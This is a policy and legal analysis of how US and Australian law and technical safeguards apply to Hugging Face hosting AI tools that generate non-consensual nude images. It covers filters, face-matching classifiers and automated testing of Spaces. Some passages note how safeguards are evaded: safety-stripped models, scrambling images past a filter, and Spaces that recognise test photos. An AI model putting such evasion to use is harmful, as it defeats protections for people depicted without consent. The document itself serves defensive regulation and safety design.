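US federal law on sexual deepfakes deals mainly with published images. Publishing one is a crime, and websites have 48 hours to take it down after a valid request, but no federal statute bans the tools. California and Minnesota have passed laws on the tools, but a federal statute that protects websites from liability for other people's content takes precedence over both. Australia regulates companies that distribute AI models, including Hugging Face, but its rules for these companies cover sexual images of children and not nudes of adults. As a result, neither country's system does much to help the colleague in the three test cases until somebody posts the picture.

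### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

The main U.S. federal law is the *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), which makes it a crime to knowingly publish a "digital forgery" of an identifiable person online without their consent. A digital forgery is a fake intimate image that a reasonable person could not tell from a real one. The Act does not cover crude fakes, which the French offence does. If the person shown is an adult, a prosecutor must also prove that the publisher intended or caused harm, and the offence does not cover images of public concern. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the person is under 18.

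Threatening to publish a forgery in order to intimidate or extort someone is also a crime, even if the forgery is never published. Making a forgery and keeping it is not an offence under the Act. The Act does not define "publish", so it is unclear whether sending the picture to one friend would count. A Space that returns an image only to the visitor who asked for it has probably not published it.

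The removal duty has applied since 19 May 2026. A "covered platform" must let the person shown, or someone acting for them, request the removal of an intimate image published without consent. The request must include a signature, enough information to find the image, a good-faith statement that it is non-consensual, and contact details. The platform must then delete the image within 48 hours and make reasonable efforts to find and delete known identical copies. UK law sets the same deadline but also requires platforms to remove copies they identify as substantially the same. In the US, the person shown might need to send a new request for every cropped version.

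Platforms that delete an image in good faith are protected from lawsuits even if the image turns out to be lawful. This gives them a good reason to delete when in doubt.

Hugging Face is probably a covered platform. The Act's definition includes any website that serves the public and "primarily provides a forum for user-generated content", and the law firm Orrick reads it broadly in *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026). Hugging Face could argue that it is mainly a store for software and a supplier of computing, but the Act's examples of user-generated content include games, which are software, and users upload most of what is on the site.

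Even so, the removal duty barely covers tools. The victim has to identify an intimate image, and neither a Space nor a file of model weights is one. If a Space's page displayed a fake nude of her as a sample, Hugging Face would have to delete the sample but could leave the Space running, so visitors could still use it to make more fake nudes of her.

### Enforcement by the Federal Trade Commission

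The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces the removal duty. When the duty took effect, the FTC (2026) began taking online complaints about platforms that had no removal process. It also warned 12 nudification websites, according to JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites to comply* (2026).

The warning letter shows that the Act fits these businesses poorly. In the template, dated 20 May, the FTC (2026) tells each recipient that it appears to be a covered platform. The only violation listed is the lack of a way to request removal. A nudification site could fix that by adding a form and still keep generating non-consensual nudes. The letter is not a formal finding, but a platform that breaks the rules risks a civil penalty of up to $53,088 per violation. If each ignored request counted as one violation, the maximum penalty for ignoring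 20 would be about $1.06 million.

The FTC can also act against unfair or deceptive business practices under a general power that the Act leaves intact. In a 2018 case mentioned in the letter, the FTC used that power against a company that disclosed people's intimate images and personal information. A case against Hugging Face could rest on the promise in its content policy to take "immediate action" on clear violations. The FTC could call that promise deceptive if it found that the company routinely left reported violations online. This seems more promising than claiming that a Space is an intimate image, though the FTC would need good evidence of how the company handles reports.

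### Section 230 and images made on demand

Section 230 of the Communications Act is the main reason American websites rarely lose lawsuits over what their users post. The section, enacted in 1996, forbids courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided, and it overrides inconsistent state laws.

Section 230 protects Hugging Face much more than the EU's exemption, which a host can lose once it knows of a specific illegal item. American courts have generally held since *Zeran v. America Online* (1997) that a website keeps its protection even after someone tells it about unlawful content. The lists of addresses that Transformer sent Hugging Face would therefore matter a good deal in a European case but might make no difference to an American civil claim.

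The TAKE IT DOWN Act partly changes this. Section 230 contains no express exception for the Act's removal duty, so a platform could try to use Section 230 as a defense against the FTC. But Congress wrote the duty later and specifically for platforms that host other people's images, and the duty would be nearly useless if Section 230 blocked its enforcement.

Section 230's protection is less clear when Hugging Face's own processors generate the nude image. The law protects Hugging Face only for information from another "information content provider", meaning anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing it. Hugging Face therefore has no protection for any image it is partly responsible for creating.

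The company's best argument comes from *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a case about a website for finding flatmates. A federal appeals court held that a website becomes a developer of content if it contributes materially to what makes the content illegal. Roommates.com was not protected for requiring users to answer questions about, for example, their sexual orientation, but it was protected for providing a blank box where they could write whatever they liked. Hugging Face's free processors are more like the blank box, because they run any program and users supply the photograph, the instruction, the code and usually the model.

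A victim could answer that the illegal part of the image is the naked body, which was in neither the photograph nor the instruction. The model generated it on Hugging Face's hardware. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested during the Supreme Court's 2023 hearing in *Gonzalez v. Google* that Section 230 might not cover generated content, although the Court decided the case without interpreting the provision. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, have also said that it should not protect generative AI.

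These doubts are most convincing for a company that trained the model, as xAI did with Grok. Hugging Face usually runs someone else's program on its computers, so a court would probably protect it from liability for an ordinary Space. Its position would be weaker for its own image widgets, because it supplied the interface as well as the computing.

A victim could also try to avoid the question by suing over the design of the service. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), parents whose sons had died in a high-speed car crash sued over a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed. An appeals court let the case proceed because the claim concerned Snap's own product rather than anything a user had published. The colleague could similarly argue that Hugging Face was negligent in giving anonymous visitors free processing time without any check on image tools. Hugging Face would reply that she is really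 complaining about its failure to moderate users' programs, which Section 230 protects. That reply is strong if she says the company should have removed the Space, but weaker if she criticises something the company designed itself, such as offering free computing without a login.

Section 230 does not block federal criminal prosecutions. It expressly leaves Section 223 of the same statute unaffected, and Congress put the new deepfake crimes there. Federal prosecutors could charge a host as well as a user, but they would have to prove that the host knowingly published the image or intentionally helped someone else publish it. General awareness that people misuse photo editors would not be enough. Courts have mostly limited the exception to prosecutions, so a victim generally can't use it to sue over the same crime.

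### Reporting child abuse material

American online services must report apparent CSAM to the CyberTipline, which the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children runs. The duty begins when the service actually knows of facts that point to a CSAM offence. It covers AI-altered images of identifiable children if the images are sexually explicit under federal law, which not every nude is.

If a Hugging Face moderator found such a picture on a model's page, the company would have to report it as soon as reasonably possible. A service with fewer than 100 million monthly users faces a fine of up to $600,000 the first time it knowingly and wilfully fails to report.

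However, the reporting duty does not require Hugging Face to search for CSAM. When a Space returns an image to one visitor and keeps no copy, nobody at Hugging Face learns of anything the company would have to report. The duty also would not have required the company to look for requests like the ones involving minors that AI Forensics logged.

### California's rule for suppliers

California's law is a better fit for Case B, the Space advertised for undressing people. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 621* (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Amendment to Section 1708.86 of the California Civil Code*. The bill lets victims sue both the people who run a "deepfake pornography service" and the companies that keep one running.

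A deepfake pornography service is a website, app or other service whose primary purpose is to digitally create nude or sexual images of people. The law treats anyone who owns, operates or controls one as having created and disclosed the images, so a victim doesn't have to show that the operator posted her picture. The law presumes that the operator knew she had not consented, unless the operator can produce her express written consent. A notice telling users not to undress people without permission is not a defence.

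A company that supplies such a service has 30 days to act after a victim or public prosecutor sends it evidence that it is enabling a service that breaks the law. If it does not take all necessary steps to stop within that time, the law presumes that it knowingly facilitated or recklessly aided the abuse. Hugging Face supplies the hosting and the processors for the Space in Case B, so it looks very much like the kind of company legislators meant to cover.

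A victim can choose statutory damages of $1,500 to $50,000 without proving the amount of their loss, or up to $250,000 if the defendant acted with malice. Public prosecutors can seek $25,000 per violation, or $50,000 with malice, and don't need to prove that anyone suffered harm.

The law does not apply to conduct that Section 230 protects. Hugging Face would argue that hosting a Space means publishing a user's program, and that California can't make it liable for refusing to stop. A prosecutor would argue that the law covers supplying processors to an abusive business, which is a service, not speech. The prosecutor's argument seems stronger when Hugging Face provides free or rented computing than when it only displays the Space's page. If a court accepted it, Hugging Face would have to stop supplying the computing, and most Spaces that run their own models could no longer make images.

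### Minnesota's ban and xAI's lawsuit

Minnesota's *H.F. No. 1606*, effective from 1 August 2026, forbids anyone who owns or controls a website, app, program or other service from allowing users to access, download or use it to nudify an image of an identifiable person. The ban applies only if the result is realistic enough that a reasonable person would believe the intimate part belonged to the person shown.

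The ban does not depend on the tool's purpose, so it can cover a general editor as well as one advertised for undressing people. It has no exception for consent and no express defence for a company that did not know or added a filter. The state can seek up to $500,000 for every unlawful access, download or use, so ten images could cost a company up to $5 million. Victims can sue for up to three times their actual damages, plus punitive damages.

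The law exempts services that require the user's "technical skill", which it defines as a substantial use of individual skill and judgement in controlling the output. This protects conventional photo software, where the user would have to paint the body by hand, but not a Space where the visitor types one sentence.

xAI challenged the law on 27 July 2026. It argues that the ban restricts speech because of its content and covers too much lawful speech, contrary to the First Amendment. The lack of a consent exception helps that argument, since the law also stops adults from making such images of themselves. The state could reply that a website can't easily tell who is in a photograph or whether they have agreed.

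The early rulings did little to settle who is right. The district court refused emergency relief because xAI had waited until three days before the law took effect to request it (AI Challenge Watch, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*). On 4 September it also denied a preliminary injunction, mainly because of the delay and because xAI had not shown irreparable harm. Minnesota could therefore enforce the law while the case continued (MPR News, *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection*, 2026). But a federal appeals court temporarily blocked the law on 2 October (MPR News, *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit*, 2026).

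AI Challenge Watch lists only First Amendment claims in xAI's challenge to the Minnesota law. xAI may have left out Section 230 because it built Grok and would struggle to argue that the images are somebody else's content. Hugging Face would have a stronger Section 230 defence, which the Minnesota law expressly preserves. Even if the law survives the challenge, it may apply to companies that run their own image generators but not to those that host other people's.

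### Australia's category for model hosts

Australia's *Online Safety (Designated Internet Services—Class 1A and Class 1B Material) Industry Standard* (2024), issued by eSafety, includes a category for companies like Hugging Face. "Designated internet services" is a broad term for websites and apps that are not social networks or messaging services. The standard took effect on 22 December 2024. It is legally binding and applies to foreign companies to the extent that they serve people in Australia.

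A "model distribution platform" is a service that lets users upload machine learning models and whose purposes include making those models available. Hugging Face clearly fits this definition. eSafety, the regulator, reads it broadly enough to include GitHub, which disputed that reading in letters that eSafety (2026) later released. GitHub said that it was built for code and blocked files over 100 MiB (about 105 megabytes), far smaller than most models. eSafety replied that distributing models need only be one of a service's purposes, and that a service poorly suited to large uploads was still covered if users could make them. It also counted supporting code, including programs that run models hosted elsewhere. On that reading, the rules cover the code of a Hugging Face Space as well as model weights.

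The standard imposes several duties on these platforms:

| Subject | What the platform must do |
|---|---|
| Terms of use | Require uploaders to take appropriate steps to minimise the risk that a model generates child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material |
| Enforcement | Enforce that term on learning of a breach, and act against a model on learning of such misuse even if nobody broke the terms |
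| Prevention | Have systems that effectively deter and disrupt attempts to make such material |
| Complaints | Offer an easy reporting tool, investigate promptly and tell the person the outcome |
| Reports to eSafety | On request, state how many models broke the terms, how the platform found them and what it did |

The prevention duty is the most demanding because it applies even if nobody has reported a particular Space. eSafety can ask what Hugging Face does to stop people using its site to make sexual images of children. The measures must be proportionate to the risk and to the service's scale and reach, and scanning technology is required only where appropriate.

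Hugging Face may also have trouble complying with the complaint rules, which bar a platform from revealing a complainant's identity to other users without express consent. The site's public report button could reveal a parent's identity to the creator of the Space they reported.

The standard does not cover non-consensual intimate images of adults. It deals with child sexual exploitation, terrorism, serious crime and violence, and drugs. Child sexual exploitation material is a wide category that can include offensive sexualised pictures of a clothed child, but it does not include nudes of adults. A separate code, eSafety's *Schedule 6 Designated Internet Services Online Safety Code* (2025), covers pornography and other age-restricted material. It mainly addresses what children can see and does little for an adult whose photograph someone has altered.

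Second, Hugging Face avoids the stricter rules for image generators. Services that let users generate high-impact material normally have to prevent child exploitation outputs, test their models and automatically detect abuse material in prompts and outputs. A note to the standard excludes model distribution platforms from that category, even if users can run the hosted models on the site. eSafety could instead argue that the author of a Space provides the image generator. That would put the strictest duties on hobbyists, who are least able to meet them, and lighter ones on the company that owns the computers.

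eSafety can issue warnings and infringement notices, accept binding promises or go to court. The maximum civil penalty is 30,000 penalty units for an individual and five times that for a company, as eSafety's *Online Safety Codes and Standards* (2025) explains. At A$330 per unit, that comes to A$9.9 million and A$49.5 million. In extreme cases a court can order a service to stop operating in Australia, but only after at least two failures to comply within 12 months and if the service poses a significant risk to community safety.

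The Australian government has proposed a broader "digital duty of care". The Department of Infrastructure's *Digital Duty of Care for Australia* (2026) lists image generators and hosting services among those the duty would cover. The duty could close the gap for adults if the final law treats non-consensual nudes as a harm that companies must prevent.

### How Hugging Face changed its terms

In November 2025, eSafety announced that Hugging Face had changed its terms of service after the regulator raised concerns about compliance (Medianet, 2025). It said Australians had downloaded models from sites like Hugging Face and used them to make sexual images of children, including real children and survivors of abuse. The new terms required all account holders to take steps to minimise the risk that models they upload will generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material.

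The wording of the current terms supports this account, because it almost exactly matches the phrase set out in the standard for platforms to use. eSafety had asked GitHub for the same clause in 2025. eSafety describes the clause as a rule for all account holders, but it may bind only Australian ones. If so, it would achieve little, since Australians can download models uploaded from other countries.

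The change imposed a duty on uploaders and, under the standard, required Hugging Face to enforce it. eSafety did not announce a filter, a review of existing models or any new protection for adults. It listed the change among its results again the following April, in a document that also mentions its January 2026 investigation of xAI under the same standard (eSafety, 2026).

The same announcement shows how a rule about children can also protect adults. eSafety had warned a UK-based company about child exploitation material, including marketing that offered "schoolgirl" images. The company ran three nudification services that received about 100,000 visits a month from Australia. In response, it withdrew all three from the country, which also stopped Australians from using them on photographs of adults.

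### Whether the July 2026 findings show enforcement

The AI Forensics findings show little sign that Hugging Face was enforcing the new term, but they do not prove that it wasn't. Eight months after the announcement, AI Forensics found hardly any filters in popular Spaces, and most of the models it tested undressed an adult on request. If Hugging Face had been pressing uploaders to reduce the risk of child abuse images, one would expect more safeguards.

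One innocent explanation could be that the uploader removed sexual images from the training data, which a search of a Space's code would not reveal. Another could be that the model undresses adults but refuses to undress children, though few models are likely to reliably tell older teenagers from adults.

Hugging Face also only has to enforce the term when it becomes aware of a breach. Before July it could say that nobody had told it which uploaders had failed to take appropriate steps, but that became harder afterwards. According to Senator Hassan's letter, published by the Joint Economic Committee, the company has reportedly acknowledged a "gap" in safeguards among some developers of image-editing tools. A company that knows of such a gap should be able to find some of the uploaders who broke the terms, although the acknowledgement is not quite an admission that particular uploaders did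 so.

The findings are more damaging under the prevention duty, which applies whether or not the company knows of a breach. If filtering the whole platform is technically impossible, as Hugging Face has reportedly said, the company would have to show that its other measures effectively deter people from making child abuse images. Banning accounts after complaints probably isn't enough, because visitors can use many Spaces without logging in.

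eSafety could settle much of this by asking for a compliance report. It has been able to do so since 22 December 2025, once a year at most, and the company must answer within two months. A request in January 2027 would cover all of 2026, including the months before and after the AI Forensics study. If the case went to court, Hugging Face would have to produce evidence of what it did to enforce its terms and that its response was appropriate. A report showing no models in breach would be hard to believe on a site with millions of them.

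### Applying both systems to the three cases

In Case A, the general image editor, the user commits no crime under the TAKE IT DOWN Act by making the nude, but he probably commits one if he posts it on Hugging Face. The company must then delete it within 48 hours of a valid request. The colleague could sue Hugging Face for providing the editor, but Section 230 would probably defeat her claim unless she persuaded a court that the company helped create the image or designed its service negligently. California's law does not apply, because making nudes is not the editor's primary purpose. Minnesota's law, as worded, would apply if the courts allowed the state to enforce it, though Section 230 might still block a claim.

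Australia's standard does not help her in Case A either, because she is an adult. Once the image is online, eSafety can use separate powers under the Online Safety Act 2021 to order its removal, normally within 24 hours. eSafety could still press Hugging Face about the editor because people might use it on photographs of children.

American state law could matter most in Case B. Under California's law, the colleague could send Hugging Face evidence about the Space, and the company would then have 30 days to stop supplying the Space. The Space's author would have little defence in California, and no obvious Section 230 protection for a tool they wrote themselves. In Australia, an author who advertises a tool for undressing people would struggle to show that they took appropriate steps to prevent its use on children. eSafety could therefore demand action over the Space even though the victim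 is an adult.

Hugging Face has its strongest American defence in Case C, because it only stores and delivers a file that somebody else made. California's law is a poor fit for bare weights, which are not a service. Minnesota's ban mentions downloads and software, so it might cover the weights. Its exemption concerns technical skill in shaping the image, so the skill needed to install and run a model at home would not count. Australia's standard deals directly with downloadable models. Its reporting rules also cover material generated with a model from the platform, so if an Australian user reported a child abuse image made on a home computer, Hugging Face would have to investigate.

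If the person in the photograph is 14 and the image is explicit enough, federal CSAM law can make it a crime to create or keep the image. Hugging Face must report the image if it learns of it, and Section 230 would not block a federal prosecution. But an American regulator would have no clear power to make the company add a filter beforehand. In all three cases, Australia's eSafety Commissioner could at least require the company to show that it has effective measures against such images, and could seek a penalty if it doesn't.

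## What safeguards a host could add to Spaces

Several of these laws depend on what a company could reasonably do. The EU's ban can depend on whether a tool has reasonable safeguards, the UK's Online Safety Act requires proportionate measures, and Australia's standard requires model hosts to deter abuse effectively. Regulators can expect much more of a host that can check images but doesn't than of one that can't. Hugging Face has reportedly said that it has no way to check images across its platform. It probably can't check every edit in every Space but can check those made by image editors that run on its free processors.

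### The feasibility claim

Hugging Face's reported position covers both visitors' prompts and the finished images, according to the letter published by the Joint Economic Committee. Senator Hassan asked whether the company had tried checking either, and which technical limits had stopped it.

A single filter that finds the prompt and the finished picture in every Space would be very hard to build, because a Space can run almost any program. One program might receive the photograph as an ordinary file, while another scrambles it in the visitor's browser first. Some Spaces send the photograph to another company's model, so Hugging Face's processors never make the image.

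Bouchaud and Faddoul reply that most popular Spaces are much more alike than this suggests. Of the 55 image-editing Spaces that Hugging Face ranked as most "trending", 83% (about 46) used Gradio, an open-source toolkit for building web demos that Hugging Face bought in 2021. Gradio gives almost every app a standard interface that other programs can call. According to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*, one request usually submits the input and another collects the result.

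Hugging Face says in its guide to ZeroGPU, its pool of free processors, that ZeroGPU currently works only with Gradio. This further supports the researchers' case, because the Spaces that get free computing from Hugging Face are also the ones where it can most easily find the prompt and the image.

Hugging Face was reportedly talking about filtering everything visitors type and receive, while Bouchaud and Faddoul built a system that tests whether a Space can undress someone. Their test takes a few requests per Space and no checks on visitors, so it could work perfectly even if Hugging Face's statement is true. But the statement is a poor excuse for doing nothing, since none of these laws requires a filter that covers the whole platform.

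The company that supplies the computing can also filter images, as OctoML did when it ran Civitai's image generator on rented servers. 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse* quotes a message on Civitai's Discord server that called OctoML's new nudity filter "very conservative" and likely to block safe images. OctoML had an easier job than Hugging Face would, because it ran one image generator rather than thousands of programs by different authors.

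### Whose job it is

TechRepublic's *Hugging Face Deepfake Tests Raise New Risks for AI Procurement* (2026) points out that the platform, the model's publisher, the app's developer and the company running the model may all be different parties. Each can say that safeguards are someone else's job. According to The Next Web, defenders of open source argue that safeguards belong in the model and in legislation, because holding a host responsible for its users' behaviour would also implicate GitHub and every cloud provider.

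A safeguard in the model has the big advantage of also protecting people from users who run the model at home, but other people can remove it. Stokel-Walker reports that in July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as having had their safety filters removed. His article is about cyberattacks, but developers can retrain image models too. A check that runs on Hugging Face's own computers is much harder for a visitor to remove. The open-source argument is therefore fairly convincing for stored files, but weak for a Space that makes the image on computers the host provides for free.

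### Eight options

| Safeguard | When it acts and who runs it | What it misses | Cost to legitimate users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review before publication | Before a Space opens; Hugging Face's staff | Changes the author makes later | Every author waits |
| Search and tag restrictions | When visitors look for a tool; Hugging Face | Direct links and untagged tools | Lawful adult tools are harder to find |
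| Required safety code | During an edit; the author installs it and Hugging Face checks | Authors who disable it | Extra work for authors, some blocked images |
| Prompt filter | Before an edit; the author or Hugging Face | Unusual wording, instructions built into the tool | Some harmless requests fail |
| Output classifier | Before the visitor sees the image; the author or Hugging Face | Sexualised images of clothed people | Blocks lawful nudes too |
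| Matching against known CSAM | When someone uploads a file; Hugging Face | Newly made images | Very few false matches |
| Withdrawal of free GPUs | After a complaint or failed test; Hugging Face | Spaces on rented or outside computers | Some hobbyists must pay or close |
| Automated testing | At launch and after each change; Hugging Face | Spaces that behave differently when tested | Some harmless Spaces go offline until staff check them |

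Staff could not review every Space. At five minutes each, 1.5 million Spaces would take 125,000 hours, or a year of full-time work for more than 70 people. Reviewing only popular image editors is realistic, since the 55 trending ones would take less than five hours. But an author could pass the review and delete the filter the next day, so Hugging Face would need to repeat at least part of the review whenever the code changed.

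Search restrictions are easy to add and would have some effect on casual users. Bouchaud and Semenzin found undressing tools just by searching for Spaces with an adult-content tag. But if Hugging Face hid everything with that tag, developers would stop using it, and moderators would lose an easy way to find these tools. A better safeguard would be to keep the tag and have staff read the pages that carry it.

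Required safety code suits Case A, the general image editor, whose author has no reason to resist a check and has probably never added one. A filter takes little work. In the few Spaces that have one, the program checks each image for explicit content before returning it and, if the check fails, shows a message asking the visitor to try another idea. Hugging Face could put such a check in Gradio or in the software that connects a Space to ZeroGPU, so that authors get it by default. The author in Case B advertises the tool for undressing people and would try to get around the check, for instance by scrambling the image before the check and unscrambling it afterwards. Hugging Face should take that Space down instead.

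A prompt filter is the weakest of these checks if used alone. Visitors to the AI Forensics dummy Spaces wrote in 33 languages, and people quickly find words that a filter doesn't recognise. An undressing tool may also have the instruction built in, so the visitor uploads a photograph and types nothing. The filter would still save computing time by stopping the most obvious requests before the model runs.

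Matching images against known CSAM would catch someone who uploaded one to a Space or posted one on a model page. It would miss an ordinary photograph of a clothed child that someone wants to alter, and it would also miss the altered picture. Matching is worth having because it makes few mistakes, but it does little about nudification.

Withdrawing free GPUs from a Space is a useful middle option between leaving it alone and deleting it. The code stays public for study, but visitors can no longer make images at Hugging Face's expense. The company could also require a working safety check for free computing. That requirement would not affect Spaces that rent a processor or send photographs elsewhere, so the company would need a rule in its terms of service too.

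### Detecting nudity and detecting consent

Bouchaud and Faddoul mention two types of output classifier for detecting nudity. NudeNet detects particular body parts, while classifiers based on CLIP, a model that links images with words, can assess the picture as a whole. Body-part detection is closer to the EU's ban, which lists the intimate parts it covers. However, this method would miss many of the sexualised clothed poses that users requested. A whole-picture classifier would catch more of those poses, but it would probably also wrongly flag more swimwear advertisements.

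Nudity alone doesn't make an image NCII, so the researchers add a face comparison. Software such as ArcFace measures how similar the face in the output is to the face in the uploaded photo. If the faces match and the output is sexual, the system flags it. This lets through nudes of invented people, which a plain nudity filter would block.

Somebody has to choose how similar two faces must be to count as a match, and the researchers admit that the choice is arbitrary. A strict threshold would miss a victim whose face the model had slightly changed, while a loose one would confuse people who merely look alike. The system also can't compare faces if the user types a celebrity's name and uploads no photograph, so the researchers suggest adding celebrity recognition. The comparison would presumably also fail if the photograph didn't show the woman's face, even if friends could recognise her from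 a tattoo.

Even a perfect version would not detect consent, because a woman who edits her own photograph produces the same result as a colleague who edits it without her knowledge. Hugging Face could block both by default and allow adult tools only from authors who verify the consent of the person shown. That would inconvenience some consenting adults, but under the EU's ban such tools are already expected to have a reliable consent system. Comparing faces might also bring the company under the GDPR's stricter rules on biometric data, which is a good reason to delete the measurements immediately.

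Research on deepfakes offers limited help. *Position* (Qiwei, Santo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 39 highly cited papers on technical defences from 2020 to 2025. None designed a defence specifically against AI-made NCII, and 34 did not mention the problem. Most of this work tries to tell synthetic images from authentic ones, which does not help a Space that edits images, because everything it returns is synthetic. *Position* also warns that such detectors could suppress legitimate expression while ignoring real intimate photographs shared without consent.

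The sample favours older papers, which have had time to collect citations, and the search terms would have missed work on nudity detection that doesn't mention deepfakes. Still, a regulator who wants to know how accurately software can recognise NCII has little evidence to consult. Hugging Face could help by publishing the error rates of any filter it tries.

### A hypothetical example of a 1% error rate

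To show the arithmetic with invented figures, suppose visitors make 100,000 edits a day, and a filter catches 90% of the abusive ones but wrongly blocks 1% of the legitimate ones. The higher of the two abuse rates is close to what AI Forensics recorded on its dummy Spaces, where about 61% of submissions sought to sexualise the person in the photograph. The lower one is a guess at the rate for a well-known general editor.

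| | 1% of edits are abusive | 60% of edits are abusive |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive edits blocked | 900 | 54,000 |
| Abusive edits missed | 100 | 6,000 |
| Legitimate edits wrongly blocked | 990 | 400 |
| Share of all blocked edits that were legitimate | 52% | 0.7% |

At the lower rate, the filter is wrong about most of the edits it blocks, so suspending an account after a single block could punish hundreds of innocent people a day. Refusing to return the picture is much easier to justify, because only one legitimate edit in a hundred fails and the visitor can try another photograph or editor. If staff spent one minute reviewing each of the 1,890 blocked edits, they would need over 31 hours a day and would see many private photographs.

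At the higher rate, false alarms hardly matter, but the filter still misses 6,000 abusive images every day. A filter is not enough for a tool like that, and Hugging Face should take the Space down or at least stop running it.

The company could tell the two situations apart without keeping any photographs, because the filter would block about 2% of edits in one and 54% in the other. A Space where the filter blocked half of all edits would be an obvious candidate for human review.

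### The August 2026 prototype

On 5 August 2026, a week after publishing the study, AI Forensics announced that it had built a prototype that tests whether an app can make NCII. Bouchaud and Semenzin say the result shows that automatic detection is technically feasible, and that deploying such a system would be "a substantial mitigation" of the risks.

The technical note by Bouchaud and Faddoul describes how a host could test Spaces automatically. A program submits a test photograph to a Space through Gradio's interface, then uses face comparison and sexual-content detection to check whether the Space has undressed the person pictured. The researchers ran their system on Hugging Face and found multiple image-editing Spaces that could undress arbitrary people. They call the approach "a reasonable first filter" and accept that it is not foolproof.

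The note does not give the number of Spaces tested, the number flagged or any error rates. The figure of 55 is only the number of trending Spaces whose software the researchers looked up. The prototype therefore shows that an outsider can find at least some of these Spaces automatically, but not what share it finds or how many harmless image editors it would wrongly flag. Hugging Face could fairly ask for those numbers before removing anything based on such a test.

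Hugging Face could easily and cheaply test whether its Spaces create nudes. If it had 10,000 image-editing Spaces and ran five ten-second edits on each, the test would take about 139 hours of GPU time, worth roughly $830 at the price it charges subscribers for extra minutes. If the test wrongly flagged 1% of them, staff would have 100 Spaces to check by hand, which is far less work than reviewing blocked edits every day. The company also wouldn't face the daily limits on free computing that outside researchers have to work within.

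A determined author could still cheat by recognising the test photograph and returning an error. Hugging Face could respond by varying the photographs and wording and using ordinary-looking accounts. About 17% of the trending editors don't use Gradio, so staff would have to test them by hand or write separate programs. Both gaps seem tolerable for general editors, whose authors mostly aren't trying to hide anything.

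Testing a model for CSAM could itself be a crime, because a successful test would create the illegal image. *Detecting inappropriate material used to train AI image generation models* (2026) proposes a way to check whether someone has fine-tuned a model on inappropriate images without generating any pictures. It combines several methods, including inspecting the model's parameters. The paper still recommends controlled experiments to test the idea, so a host could not rely on it yet. The check would also miss a general image editor that can undress children without having trained on such images.

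For now, the practical approach is to test Spaces with AI-generated pictures of adults. If a Space undresses an adult on request, the host should treat it as a risk to children too, unless its author can show otherwise.

### Why none of this binds Case C

In Case C the user downloads the weights and runs them at home. Hugging Face can't filter his prompts, inspect his images or cut off his computing power. He can delete any safety check included in the download. Hawkins and colleagues note that people can also fine-tune open models on new data after downloading them, so a model that originally refused to make nudes may later produce them.

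The host can still control the download, for example by gating the files so that users must meet some condition to access them. Stokel-Walker found a model on Hugging Face, stripped of its safeguards, that only required users to accept conditions. Anyone can do that, so it would stop very few people. Gating would be more useful if someone reviewed each request, or if Hugging Face kept a record that could help the police trace a user later. Either would burden the many people who download image models for ordinary work, so it makes sense only for unusually risky files.

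Removal is a stronger safeguard, especially for weights or LoRAs adapted to undress people. It cuts off new users, though it can't recall existing copies. A host that removes a file should also review the rest of the uploader's account, because removing files one at a time works badly. A month after Hugging Face took down a model marketed for cyberattacks, its uploader still had several others there that were advertised as unrestricted.

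### Where Civitai's models went

When a host removes such files in bulk, users may try to save them elsewhere, as Civitai's users did. After Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025 under pressure from payment processors, it deleted at least 50,000 of them, according to research by Wagner and Cetinic that 404 Media used. Civitai gave uploaders "a short period of time" before removing the models. Users had already begun organising an archive in a Discord channel that grew to hundreds of members. Some shared a program that copied Civitai models to Hugging Face in batches, and Hugging Face also hosted the program.

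The ban made the models harder to find, so Qiwei and colleagues are too pessimistic when they cite the episode as an example of moderation that only moves the problem to another site. 404 Media traced about 5,000 models to Hugging Face, roughly a tenth of those deleted. It may have missed some, and more copies surely existed elsewhere. But the copies had generic names, so users had to know about a separate website that matched the old names to the new addresses.

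The archivists' website listed each model's digital fingerprint with links to the copies, so Hugging Face could have used it to find and delete those files and to block further uploads with the same fingerprints. An uploader can defeat an exact match by changing the file slightly, but then the archive's index stops working for that copy until somebody updates it.

Civitai's notice period was fair to uploaders with lawful models, but it also gave archivists time to save the others. A host planning a similar ban could freeze downloads on the day it announces the rule and still let uploaders appeal. It could also send fingerprints of the banned models to other hosts before deleting anything. If Civitai had done so, Hugging Face would have known in May which models to expect, two months before a journalist found the copies.

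## How regulators, politicians and the company responded

Officials in Paris, Brussels and Washington reacted within two days of the AI Forensics study, but none initially opened a formal case against Hugging Face. The company reportedly acknowledged a "gap" in safeguards and said it was working on it.

| Date (2026) | What happened | Type of step | Legal effect on Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
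| 28 July | AI Forensics published its study | Private research | None directly |
| By 30 July | Sarah El Haïry referred the matter to the Commission, Pharos and Arcom | Referral | None until one of them acts |
| 30 July | The Commission said it was examining the findings | Public statement | None |
| 30 July | Senator Hassan sent her questions, due by 20 August | Request for information | None; she could not penalise a late reply |
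| 31 August | The Commission designated ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox as very large services | Formal decision on other companies | None |
| 2 December | The EU's ban on nudification systems began to apply | Law | Authorities can order the removal of illegal tools, and the company risks its exemption if it knowingly leaves them up |

### The French referral

On 30 July, Loupia (2026) reported in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* that Sarah El Haïry, France's High Commissioner for Children, had referred the findings to the European Commission, the police reporting service Pharos and the platform regulator Arcom. A referral is a request to look into something, and it doesn't charge Hugging Face with an offence or oblige anyone to open a case. French-language searches on 6 December 2026 found no public answer from any of the three bodies, but the police may still have acted, because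 French criminal investigations are confidential.

Arcom is probably the most useful of the three, because it likely supervises Hugging Face under the Digital Services Act (DSA). El Haïry probably could not use the DSA's formal complaint procedure, which is for a service's users and their representatives, but Arcom can ask questions without a complaint. Since her job concerns children, her best argument is that Hugging Face must keep minors safe on its platform.

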